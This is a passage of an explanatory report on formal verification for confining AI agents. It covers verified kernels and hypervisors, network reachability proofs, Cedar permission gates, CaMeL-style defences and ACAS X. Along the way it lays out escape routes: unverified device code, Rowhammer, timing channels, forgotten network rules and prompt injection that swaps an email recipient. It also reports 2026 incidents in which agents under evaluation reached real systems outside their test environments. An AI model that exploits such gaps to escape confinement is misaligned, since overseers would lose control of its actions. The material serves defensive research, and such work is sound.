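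The original proof by Klein and colleagues covers functional correctness: the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The specification describes the effect of each request to the kernel without saying how the kernel achieves it, and is about a third as long as the code. The proof considers one step at a time:

$$R(\sigma, s) \;\wedge\; s \to s' \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \exists\, \sigma'.\;\; \sigma \to \sigma' \;\wedge\; R(\sigma', s')$$

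Here $s$ is a state of the real kernel, $\sigma$ is a state of the specification, and $R$ holds when the two correspond. Whenever the code moves from $s$ to $s'$, the specification must allow a move from $\sigma$ to some $\sigma'$ that corresponds to $s'$. If the kernel and the specification start in corresponding states, they remain in corresponding states for as long as the kernel runs.

For confining AI, the most useful feature of the proof is that it covers every possible program that runs on the kernel, including a malicious one. Klein and colleagues achieve this by letting those programs change any data they have access to, in any way.

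Functional correctness alone does not isolate programs from each other, since a kernel could correctly implement a specification that lets every program read all data. seL4 controls access through capabilities, tokens that each give a program particular rights to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel. Later proofs of integrity and confidentiality show that a program cannot change data without the right capability or learn information without authorisation. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original verification, has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

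The designer still decides which capabilities each component gets. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* that downloading seL4 isn't enough to get a verified system, because some configurations have no proof and isolation depends on how engineers design and start up the rest of the system.

About 20 of the roughly 25 person-years spent on seL4 went into the proof, with 11 spent on work specific to this kernel and 9 on tools and libraries. Some press reports have mistaken these person-years for calendar years. Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and the start of a port to another processor.

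The effort needed to keep the proof valid varies widely with the change to the kernel. When Klein and colleagues added a simple new request that programs can make to the kernel, they updated the proof in less than a week. A change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke invariants that much of the existing proof relied on.

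### Where the proofs stop

seL4's verification covers only one processor core at a time, although work on several cores is in progress. It also leaves out some hardware that matters for isolation. Network cards and graphics processors can copy data to and from memory directly, bypassing the checks that apply to ordinary programs. Many machines have a separate unit that limits which memory each device can reach. According to seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes this unit into account. Engineers who give an untrusted program control of such a device therefore depend on code and settings outside the proofs.

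Recent bugs in seL4, like the failures in the lean-zip experiment, were outside what the proofs covered. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a kernel-crashing defect that had been present since version 4.0.0, but only in unverified configurations for running virtual machines on x86 processors. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a possible crash in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm, and Klein and colleagues had assumed that cache management was correct. Version 17.0.0 fixed further problems in unverified code, and the foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of them. The foundation does not say whether Anthropic searched the verified code just as hard, so these reports are weaker evidence for the pattern than they seem, but they do show that an attacker should look first at unverified code.

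Hardware faults are a more basic limit, because the hardware belongs to the trusted base. Heiser says that if the hardware misbehaves, the kernel's guarantees no longer hold. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program accesses some memory cells so often that data in neighbouring cells changes, and no kernel proof rules that out.

Even correctly working hardware can leak information through timing. When two programs share a cache, a small, fast memory, one program's activity can push the other's data out. The second program's next read then takes longer, and the delay may reveal something about what the first was doing. seL4's confidentiality proof covers information stored in the kernel but not these timing channels, as Trustworthy Systems acknowledges. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, consider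 ordinary process isolation too weak to protect secrets from malicious code on the same machine, and they verify a design in which suitable hardware also separates the programs' timing. A simpler precaution is to keep passwords and keys on a different machine from the one that runs a capable agent.

### The HACMS programme

Few projects have measured whether verified software stops attackers. The best known is HACMS, a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build software that would stop hackers from taking over vehicles remotely. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A red team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before the work began and again after each phase. They had the source code and design documents, but they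 could not attack the vehicles physically, and everyone assumed the hardware was correct.

| Stage | Main changes | Red team's access | Result after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | None | Vehicles, source code and documents | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle; control of the quadcopter in flight |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Most software rewritten; all messages authenticated | Source code and documents; wireless attacks only | No break-in |
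| Phase 2, both aircraft | seL4 separates critical code from Linux | As in phase 1, plus full control of Linux on board | No remote break-in and no escape from the Linux partition |

In phase 1, the researchers rewrote the quadcopter's flight control and radio communication in a language that rules out memory errors, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the system was free of memory errors, dropped any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and eventually delivered every valid message it received to the motor controller. The proofs didn't cover how well the quadcopter flew, and most of the code had no proof of full functional correctness. An attacker could also still jam the radio.

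Phase 2 is closer to the problem of confining an AI agent. The quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the verified security-critical code, including all communication with the ground, and the other ran Linux with an unverified camera application. Boeing's engineers arranged the helicopter's software similarly. The red team then received administrator rights inside Linux and could run any code there. During one flight they destroyed the camera application, but all flight-critical functions kept working.

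The phase 1 result is weaker evidence for proofs than it appears. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so message authentication without any proof would have stopped the attack that first took it over. The researchers also changed the processor, the operating system and the programming language, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. Phase 2 is better evidence because the attackers started inside the machine, where authentication could not help and the kernel was the main barrier. However, the red team did not attack an unverified microkernel in the same arrangement for comparison, and six weeks is short compared with how long an attacker that does not tire could keep trying.

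In phase 3, the researchers gave both aircraft a geofence, which is a runtime monitor that overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a permitted area. On the helicopter, they proved the geofence functionally correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. Malware could not make the helicopter leave its zone, whether a maintenance worker loaded it or it came preinstalled on a camera. This result is encouraging for AI because it did not depend on keeping the malware out.

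### Verified isolation in a commercial cloud

Many AI agents run in virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers that share one physical server. A program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart, much as a kernel separates ordinary programs. Researchers had verified hypervisors before any large cloud company used a verified one. In 2021, Columbia Engineering presented SeKVM as the first formally verified system for cloud computing.

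Amazon has since put the method into commercial use. On servers with its Graviton5 processors, a component called the Nitro Isolation Engine controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The main hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it cannot access them directly. It must send each request to the Isolation Engine, which checks it before acting. As with seL4, keeping these decisions out of the Isolation Engine leaves it small enough to verify.

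Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle, up from about 260,000 when Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced the project. The proofs show that the verified operations behave as specified, that operations on one virtual machine leave another's private state alone, and that private data stays hidden. The confidentiality property is a form of noninterference:

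$$s \sim_o t \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{step}(s) \sim_o \text{step}(t)$$

If the states $s$ and $t$ look the same to an observer $o$, they must still look the same after one step, even if their private data differ. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates a violation with two machines that each have one public and one private register. Suppose both public registers contain 0, while one private register contains 0 and the other contains 1. If a program sets the public register to 1 whenever the private register is 1, the observer can tell the machines apart and learns the private value. The real theorem makes exceptions for information that a virtual machine is allowed to disclose, so a reviewer has to check those exceptions too.

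Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs currently cover the core operations for starting, running and stopping a virtual machine. The proofs depend on the Rust compiler and the hardware being correct. Chong and colleagues list management of attached devices and the interrupt controller among the functions still to be verified. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would allow outside experts to judge these limits.

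Unlike seL4's current proofs, this work targets large multi-core servers, and customers on Graviton5 get the protection automatically. But it only isolates virtual machines from each other. It doesn't separate two agents in the same virtual machine, or stop an agent from using a network connection that its virtual machine has open.

### Proving that no network path exists

A network's configuration lists which machines may connect to which others. The individual rules are simple, but together they can allow something that nobody intended. A tool can check this automatically by working out every machine that is reachable from a given starting point:

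$$S_0 = \{\text{agent}\}, \qquad S_{i+1} = S_i \cup \{\, y : x \to y \text{ is allowed for some } x \in S_i \,\}$$

Each round adds the machines that those already in the set can contact. When a round adds nothing, the set is complete. If the forbidden machine isn't in it, the set is a proof that the agent can't reach that machine, because anyone can check that the set contains the agent and that no rule lets a machine in the set contact one outside it.

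Take four machines: one that runs the agent, a file server, a log server and a production database. The agent must not be able to reach the database. Engineers write three rules:

| Connection allowed | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Agent → file server | The agent reads its working files |
| Agent → log server | The agent's actions go into a log |
| Database → log server | The database's activity goes into the same log |

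The search starts from the agent, and the first round adds the file server and the log server. Neither can open a connection to anything else, so the search ends there and the agent cannot reach the database.

Now suppose an engineer once copied old logs into the database and forgot to remove the rule that allowed it (log server → database). The first round gives the same result, but the second adds the database, and the tool reports the path agent → log server → database. A person checking for a rule that connects the agent directly to the database would find none. Deleting the forgotten rule restores the proof.

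The calculation assumes that an agent can take control of any machine it can contact. This is pessimistic, since the log server may do nothing except store text. A different kind of analysis checks only whether a single message can travel from the agent to the database through the network's routers and filters. Here it would find no such message, and would miss the possibility that the agent takes over the log server and reaches the database from there. The pessimistic analysis is safer for confining a capable agent, though it raises more false alarms.

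Real rules refer to ranges of addresses and types of traffic. Two ordinary internet addresses and two port numbers make up 96 bits, which is far too many combinations to try one by one. Instead, a tool can translate the rules into a formula and use an SMT solver to look for a message that gets through. Cloud providers already offer tools that analyse network paths automatically. The trusted base includes the tool's description of how the network equipment behaves and the list of machines and connections. A wireless link or shared disk missing from that list won't appear in any path.

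Both kinds of proof are needed because the network analysis shows that the rules allow no forbidden path, while a verified kernel or hypervisor can stop the agent from tampering with the software that enforces those rules. The same analysis works within a single seL4 machine, with programs in place of computers and capabilities in place of network rules.

### The 2026 incidents

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real systems outside their test environments. Those systems were elsewhere on the network, so the boundary between the test environment and the outside world had failed.

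A kernel proof would have covered only those cases in which an agent got out by breaking the kernel or hypervisor beneath it. An agent that uses a connection its environment permits does not violate any isolation property, and seL4 would deliver its messages as specified. So an agent reaching an outside system is not, by itself, an argument for verified kernels.

A configuration proof would have caught a connection left open by mistake if someone had specified that the test environment must have no outside access and the tool had analysed the settings actually in force. It would not have prevented an agent from misusing a service it was supposed to reach. If that service needs outside access, the path through it is deliberate, and the engineers must either verify the service's code or redesign the test to work without the service. The pessimistic analysis would at least show them that they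 depend on it.

Closing the network paths would make the kernel more important, because an agent that can find flaws in operating systems has less reason to look for them while it can escape more easily through the network.

### Risk reduction, tractability and cost

Isolation proofs can reduce risk substantially, but how much depends on which escape route they close. For present test environments, proving the configuration correct probably prevents more harm per dollar than proving the kernel correct, since one forgotten rule can let an agent out even if the kernel has no flaws. Verified kernels and hypervisors matter most for agents that are good at attacking software and for machines that run several customers' work side by side. Rules on individual tool calls, rather than isolation, address harm that an agent does through access it legitimately has.

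Network reachability is among the easiest properties to verify formally. It is short to state, and the proof is automatic once the tool has the network configuration. Small kernels and hypervisors can also be verified, as seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine show, but proofs about devices are incomplete and guarantees about timing require hardware support. Verifying all of Linux is not currently realistic.

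A new kernel proof is expensive, but many users can share it. Klein and colleagues expected that repeating their work would take about twice the effort normally estimated for a similar kernel without proofs, and AI agents that write proofs should lower that figure. A verified kernel can be nearly as fast as an unverified one. Fisher and colleagues report that passing a message takes 227 processor cycles in seL4 and 206 in a comparable unverified kernel. For a network, most of the work is keeping the inventory of machines complete and deciding which paths to forbid. A check for forbidden paths can then run before every change.

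Engineers can benefit from a verified kernel without rewriting an agent's tools by running Linux and everything the agent needs inside one partition, as HACMS did. With seL4's current proofs, however, the whole machine would be limited to a single core.

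## Permission rules for agents that use software tools

A customer-service agent that handles refunds needs access to the refund system, so isolation cannot limit which refunds it makes. Limiting them requires a gate, a separate program between the agent and its tools that checks each proposed call against written rules and allows only the calls they permit.

### How the gate works

A language model uses a tool by writing text that names the tool and its inputs, such as "refund, order 12345, £80". Ordinary software then reads the text and makes the call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) puts its controls at this step. Its paper *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as untrusted, because it can make confident mistakes and is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in something the model reads.

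Nobody has to verify the model, just as nobody has to verify the programs that run on seL4. The proof covers every call $c$ that any model could propose, and it has two parts:

$$\text{runs}(c) \Rightarrow \text{permitted}(c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{permitted}(c) \Rightarrow \text{safe}(c)$$

The first part is that no call reaches a tool without passing the gate. AWS's gate checks only calls that go through its gateway, so an agent that also has the payment system's password and a direct connection to it could bypass the gate. Preventing that requires isolation beneath the tools. The second part is that the rules permit only calls with the desired property, and most work on permission languages addresses this part.

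The gate also has to rely on the facts in the request. In an AWS example, premium customers get a discount if they order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot change, but the model supplies the quantity, so the gate can't verify that an order listed as 50 items is really that large. Another AWS rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. AWS says the gate will always deny such refunds, but the model also supplies the order date, so a wrong date would let a late refund through. The refund tool would be safer if it looked up the date itself.

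Some tools do too much in one call for this kind of check. If the tool is "run this script", a rule about the call does little to limit what the script does. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a system that runs scripts in a small language with no built-in access to the machine and checks each operation against the rules when the script attempts it.

### The Cedar policy language

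AWS writes its rules for agents in Cedar, an open-source language that it first developed to control what people can do in ordinary applications. A Cedar rule, or policy, either permits or forbids an action. It can specify who is acting, what they are doing, what they are doing it to, and under which conditions. This one permits refunds of up to £100:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
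when { context.input.amount > 0 && context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

Cedar allows a request $r$ if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does:

$$\text{allow}(r) \iff \big(\exists\, p \in \text{Permits}:\; p(r)\big) \;\wedge\; \neg\big(\exists\, f \in \text{Forbids}:\; f(r)\big)$$

With no rules, Cedar denies everything. One matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules, regardless of their order, so adding a "forbid" rule can never give an agent a new permission. A security team can therefore set a limit that other teams cannot override by adding "permit" rules.

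In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe a model of the language in Lean, with 1,673 lines of definitions and 5,714 lines of proof. They proved that the model follows the rules above and always finishes. They also proved that if Cedar's validator accepts a policy, running that policy never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name. While writing the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator.

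Customers use a separate program of about 15,700 lines of Rust, which the team tested against the Lean model but did not prove correct. Each day, the tests generate millions of random policies and requests and compare the two programs' answers. This and related testing found 21 more bugs. Disselkoen and colleagues considered verifying the Rust code directly but judged in 2024 that the available tools, including Aeneas, weren't good enough. Agents have since used Aeneas to verify parts of SymCrypt, so direct verification may now be practical.

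If a policy causes an error, Cedar ignores it and decides using the others, which can surprise someone who writes rules by hand. Ignoring a "permit" is safe, but ignoring a "forbid" may allow the action it was meant to stop. For example, one rule might permit all refunds while another forbids any refund that would take the day's total above £1,000. A request for an enormous amount can make the sum too large for Cedar's integers, causing an error, so Cedar skips the "forbid" and allows the refund. The validator doesn't catch this because it checks types, not the size of sums. Putting the limit in the "permit" rule is safer, because an error then leads to a denial.

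### Proving that no request gets through

Cedar can also translate a set of policies into a formula for an SMT solver, which considers every possible request. To prove that no refund above £100 ever gets through, the tool asks the solver for a request that satisfies:

$$\text{allow}(r) \;\wedge\; \text{action}(r) = \text{Refund} \;\wedge\; \text{amount}(r) > 100$$

The solver looks for a request that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds for every request that fits the schema, which lists the permitted actions and data types. If there is one, the solver returns it as an example that a person can read. It would find the enormous refund, because the translation also covers errors. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) reports that translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the questions tested.

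Cedar's designers made this possible by omitting general loops and preventing rules from changing data. But a mistake in the translation could still make the solver prove the wrong thing. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) rules out such mistakes with Lean proofs that the analyses are sound and complete. For an analysis that checks whether a set of policies denies all requests, "sound" means that if it reports that they do, no request gets through. "Complete" means that any counterexample it reports is a real request that the policies would allow. The proofs assume that the solver is correct.

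The models took 158 person-hours and the proofs 505, together about four months of full-time work. Torlak then modelled and proved five analyses in one working day. One of them shows that two sets of policies never allow the same request. This is enough to check the refund limit, because a developer can write a second set that allows only refunds above £100 and prove that it has no request in common with the real one. Maintenance has taken little time so far. Adding support for labels on data took four days, and adding dates and times took eight. An earlier attempt with a different proof tool had produced about 8,000 lines for only part of the language and was hard to maintain.

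Torlak's Lean versions are fast enough for a demonstration tool, which found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications. AWS's production service uses a Rust version and compares its answers with the Lean version's every day. As with Cedar itself, the proof covers the Lean model, and the evidence for the production code comes from testing.

### Amazon's AgentCore Policy

AWS made AgentCore Policy, which controls agents' tool calls, generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway intercepts each call and blocks it unless a policy permits it. The gateway also gives the agent a list of tools, which leaves out any that the policies would always deny.

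Companies can write Cedar policies directly or describe them in plain English for a language model to translate. The validator checks that the translated policy refers to real tools and inputs. The solver then looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, such as a customer having both gold and platinum status at once. AWS says this process "significantly improves" the accuracy of the translation but gives no figures.

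The solver is also useful when rules change. In an AWS example, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule did not, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. The analysis shows that the new policies are more permissive, so a reviewer doesn't have to work out the logic and can just check whether the company meant to allow more.

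### A refund limit, per call and per day

Suppose an agent may refund up to £100 per call, an example similar to one David Richardson of AWS gave VentureBeat. The solver can prove that no permitted call exceeds the limit. But the agent could still pay out £5,000 by making fifty £100 calls that each comply with the rule.

To limit the total, the gate has to remember what it has already permitted. Let $T$ be today's total, starting at zero, and suppose that the company wants to limit it to £1,000. The gate permits a refund of $a$ only if:

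$$0 < a \le 100 \quad\text{and}\quad T + a \le 1000$$

When the gate permits a refund of $a$, it replaces $T$ with $T + a$. The invariant is that $T$ never exceeds £1,000. This holds at the start of the day, when $T$ is zero. A denied request leaves $T$ unchanged, and the gate permits a request only if $T + a$ is at most £1,000. So the gate never permits more than £1,000 of refunds in a day, however many calls the agent makes. Of the fifty calls, it permits the first ten and denies the other forty.

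The condition $a > 0$ matters more now. Without it, the agent could request a refund of minus £1,000. Even if the payment system rejected that request, the gate would already have lowered the total, allowing ten more refunds.

| Rule | What can be proved | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| £100 per call | No permitted refund exceeds £100 | Fifty calls pay out £5,000 |
| Also £1,000 per calendar day | Permitted refunds never exceed £1,000 in a day | £2,000 within a few minutes, half before midnight and half after |
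| Also £1,000 in any 24 hours | Permitted refunds never exceed £1,000 in any 24 hours | £1,000 every day, all to the wrong people |

These proofs assume that the gate handles requests one at a time and that each permitted refund causes at most one payment, even if a reply gets lost and the software retries. In practice, agents often make several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example from AWS in which the limit is $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has finished. A rule that adds up completed transfers permits all three, because the total is still zero at each check. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then denies the third transfer.

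Ordinary Cedar policies can check only the current request, so in August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can refer to earlier calls. These rules can count calls, add up amounts or require an earlier approval. According to InfoQ, Cedar's automatic analysis doesn't work on them. Companies can therefore enforce limits that depend on earlier calls, but can't use the analysis to verify them as they could with simpler limits.

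Dividing the proof in two should recover much of this. Dogwood already turns a condition about the past into a value that it passes to Cedar. A solver could prove that the rule is right whenever that value is right, and a separate proof, written once, could show that the software calculates the value correctly. The second proof would still depend on an event log with reliable timestamps and no missing or forged entries.

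A more basic limitation is that AWS's service keeps a separate history for each session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new session starts a new count. With a limit of £1,000, five sessions can pay out £5,000. A limit on the daily total would be better placed in the payment system, which handles refunds from every session and can check and update the total in a single step.

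### Research systems that follow rules, tasks and data

Several research systems put a gate between an agent and its tools but differ in what they check. *AgentSpec* (2025) uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment above a certain amount, the system asks the user to confirm it. The same format works for agents that run code, control robots or drive cars. A rule can also respond by having the model examine its own conduct. That may catch mistakes, but the outcome then depends on the unverified model, so a proof about the gate can't guarantee it.

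*Progent* (2025) tries to give an agent only the permissions that its current task requires. People can write rules that allow or forbid particular calls, and a language model can also write rules for each request and update them as the work proceeds. This could avoid the need for one set of permissions broad enough for every task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that if a tool returns hostile text, the update may loosen the rules by mistake. The gate would then enforce the rules correctly even though an attacker had influenced them.

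As a remedy, people could write a fixed outer limit and use Cedar's analysis to check that the model's new rules allow only requests that the limit also allows. Torlak has verified an analysis that makes this comparison. The model could then tailor the rules to the task, but hostile text could not make them allow a request outside the limit.

Neither approach prevents data leaks through a permitted tool. Suppose Bob emails a user to request a report, and the user asks an agent to send it. The agent must read Bob's message and send a file, so the rules have to permit both. If an attacker replaces Bob's address in the message with another, the agent can send the report there using only permitted kinds of call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that sandboxes have the same weakness, because if email is permitted, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out sensitive data in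 a plausible message.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, addresses this by tracking where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains its design, which builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to separate planning from reading:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second model reads untrusted material, such as Bob's email, and extracts values from it. It cannot call tools or send instructions to the first model.
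3. An interpreter runs the plan. It labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

The email can no longer change the plan, but it can still supply a false address. The labels catch this if the policy lets the agent send a value $v$ to a person $u$ only when $u$ is one of its permitted readers. When the agent combines two values, the usual rule in information-flow security is that the result may go only to people who could read both:

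$$\text{readers}(v \text{ combined with } w) = \text{readers}(v) \cap \text{readers}(w)$$

If Alice and Bob may read the report, and Bob and Carol may read the price list, only Bob may receive a summary of both. The attacker is not a permitted reader, so the policy blocks the message. This works only if the labels are right. If the company has mistakenly marked the report as public, the policy does not stop it from going to the attacker.

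Labels show who may receive a value, but they can't show whether it is true. If Bob's email contains a false invoice, CaMeL can record that the bank details came from the email, but someone still has to write a rule that payments may go only to accounts on the company's list of suppliers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also notes that Python's flexible types and error handling make plans hard to analyse before they run. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, which can express the order of events, to check plans in advance. This would also allow rules that require something to happen eventually, such as "every customer who returns an item eventually gets a refund". A gate that only blocks calls cannot enforce such rules.

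Dogwood protects data more coarsely. A rule can stop an agent from contacting outsiders once it has read confidential data. This needs no labels on individual values, but it also blocks harmless messages to outsiders for the rest of the session. A new session starts with an empty history, so an agent that saved the data in its notes could read the notes later and send the data out, unless the rules also treat the notes as confidential.

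| System | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar in AgentCore | The current call | Cannot limit totals or sequences |
| Dogwood | The call and the session's history | No automatic proofs; a new session clears the history |
| AgentSpec | An event and its conditions | Some responses rely on the model |
| Progent | Whether the task requires the call | Hostile text may influence updates to the rules |
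| CaMeL | The source and permitted readers of each input | Needs correct labels; plans are hard to analyse in advance |

A fair ranking would require running these systems on the same tasks and attacks, and measuring how many attacks succeed, how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes and how much time the gate adds. The attack success rate alone is misleading because a gate that denies every call stops every attack. Simple rules should take negligible time to evaluate. In tests by Disselkoen and colleagues, Cedar's production program took a median of 10 microseconds per decision. Dogwood may slow down as the history grows, and systems that make extra calls to a language model, as CaMeL and Progent can, will usually add far more delay than the rules do.

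### Where the rules go wrong

A mistranslated rule can pass every automatic check. For example, a company's handbook might allow "refunds of up to £100 per customer", and a model might translate this into a limit of £100 per call. The translated rule refers to a real tool, contains no contradiction, and neither allows everything nor denies everything. The solver cannot detect the error because the formula doesn't include the handbook's per-customer limit.

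A related AWS product, Automated Reasoning checks, tests an AI system's written answers against company policy. It translates each answer into logic and then applies formal rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* says that failures can come from either step, and the product can flag ambiguous translations. AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" in the title of a 2025 announcement. Even at 99%, about 100 of every 10,000 verdicts would be wrong. Unlike a mistake in translating one answer, a mistake in translating a policy rule affects every case the rule covers.

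Companies could find some of these mistakes by having two models translate the handbook separately, then using the solver to find a request that the two translations treat differently. A manager who can't read Cedar can still decide what should happen, for example whether a customer who has already received £100 should get another £50. But both models may misread the handbook in the same way, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a careful human review.

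In December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, which is meant to automate more of this work. According to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, Greenlight derives rules from business processes, security policies and agents' past behaviour. Using past behaviour is risky because the rules may permit agents' existing mistakes, such as giving refunds too freely.

Even correctly translated rules permit some harm. A gate can check the amount of a refund but not whether the customer deserves it, because the request doesn't contain that information. Someone who learns what to say to the agent could collect £100 at a time until they reach the daily limit, so the proof limits the loss but doesn't prevent it.

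Rules can also be too strict. If 1,000 agents each make 200 calls a day and the gate wrongly stops 1 per cent of them, reviewing each blocked call for 30 seconds takes nearly 17 hours of work a day. Reviewers will start approving calls without reading them, or managers will loosen the rules. The pressure is mostly to loosen them, because users complain when a gate blocks legitimate work but may never notice when it permits too much. AWS lets companies run session-based policies in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them, which helps to find excessive denials before enforcement begins. Comparing each change with the previous rules would then show whether a fix for one complaint had also permitted something else.

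Some large companies are still cautious. Delta Air Lines was a development partner for Greenlight, but its agents still work under human supervision, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Delta also built its own switch that cuts off an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold.

### Risk reduction, tractability and cost

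Permission rules can greatly reduce risk when harm depends on something the gate can check, such as an amount of money, a recipient or the deletion of a database. They work the same way whether the agent has made a mistake, been manipulated by a prompt injection or set out to cause harm. They do much less when the harm depends on judgement, as in bad advice or an undeserved refund. In those cases, a proof can often guarantee only a limit on the total damage.

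Limits on individual calls are highly tractable because people can state them in a line or two and a solver can prove them in milliseconds. Limits on totals are only slightly harder in theory, but current products handle them poorly. Information-flow rules need reliable data labels, which many companies would have to create first.

Companies that use Cedar pay little for its proofs, because the language and proofs are open source and Torlak's 663 hours of work benefit every user. Their main expense is deciding what each agent may do and revising the rules as their tools and business change. It makes sense to start with the few tools that can cause large or irreversible losses, since a short set of rules is easier to review and less likely to obstruct ordinary work.

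## Aircraft collision avoidance

Whether advice to a pilot is safe depends on how two aircraft move over the following minute, so proving it safe requires a model of flight. This makes the advice harder to check than a refund, which a gate on software tools can check using the request and a running total.

Large airliners carry TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed when there is a risk of collision. It is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. Its successor, ACAS X, has several versions. ACAS Xa gives airliners the same kind of vertical advice as TCAS, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes both TCAS and ACAS X as accepted international standards.

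Collision avoidance has become the standard example in this field mainly because failure has an agreed numerical definition. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If $r$ is the horizontal distance in feet and $h$ the difference in height, the system must prevent:

$$|r| \le 500 \;\wedge\; |h| \le 100$$

A few distances, speeds and angles describe an encounter, there are few possible advisories, and engineers understand aircraft motion well. Researchers also published a set of small neural networks for collision avoidance, so anyone with a new verification method could test it on them.

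### Safe regions for ACAS X

ACAS X looks up its advice to pilots in a large table. To compute the table, the designers gave near collisions a large penalty and alerts a small one, then calculated which advisory had the best expected result in each situation. They accepted a little more risk in return for fewer alerts because pilots lose trust in a system that interrupts them too often.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues found the table too complex to verify directly, so they worked out independently when each advisory is safe, proved those conditions correct and compared the table with them (*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, 2016).

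Take an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Let $r_v$ be the speed at which the aircraft approach each other horizontally, $h$ the other aircraft's height relative to one's own at the start, and $h_{\min}(t)$ the least height that a pilot who obeys could have gained after $t$ seconds. If the other aircraft flies level, the advisory is safe if, at every moment $t$:

$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \;\;\vee\;\; h < h_{\min}(t) - 100$$

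Either the two aircraft are far enough apart horizontally, or the other aircraft is more than 100 feet below the lowest path the pilot's aircraft could be on.

Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height, head-on, and close at 1,000 feet per second. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft then takes up to about 5.55 seconds to gain 100 feet, during which the gap can shrink by 5,550 feet. The two aircraft must also stay 500 feet apart horizontally until then, so the advisory is safe only if they start more than about 6,050 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, that distance rises to about 11,050 feet.

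Jeannin and colleagues proved the general conditions in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The proofs cover every way of obeying an advisory, not just the slowest climb. But they assume that both aircraft keep a constant horizontal speed and direction, and that the other aircraft also keeps a constant vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses for restricting the other aircraft so severely, which limits how far the guarantees apply to real encounters.

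The comparison with the table covered 648 billion states and took about eight days on ten machines with 48 processor cores each. In about 15 billion of the 196 billion states with no previous advisory, the table's advice failed the safety condition even though another advisory would have met it. In many of these states the advice was not a mistake, because ACAS X may begin with mild advice and strengthen it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second condition that allows for a later correction. The table's advice also failed this condition in between 32 million and 899 million states, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations.

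In one failure, the advice itself could cause a collision. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. Another is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two will pass in 20 seconds. Without advice, the first aircraft would climb 660 feet by then and the second would descend to 100 feet above the first one's starting height, leaving a safe 560 feet between them. But the table advises the first pilot not to climb. If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 70 feet, and the two pass about 30 feet apart vertically unless later advice corrects the mistake.

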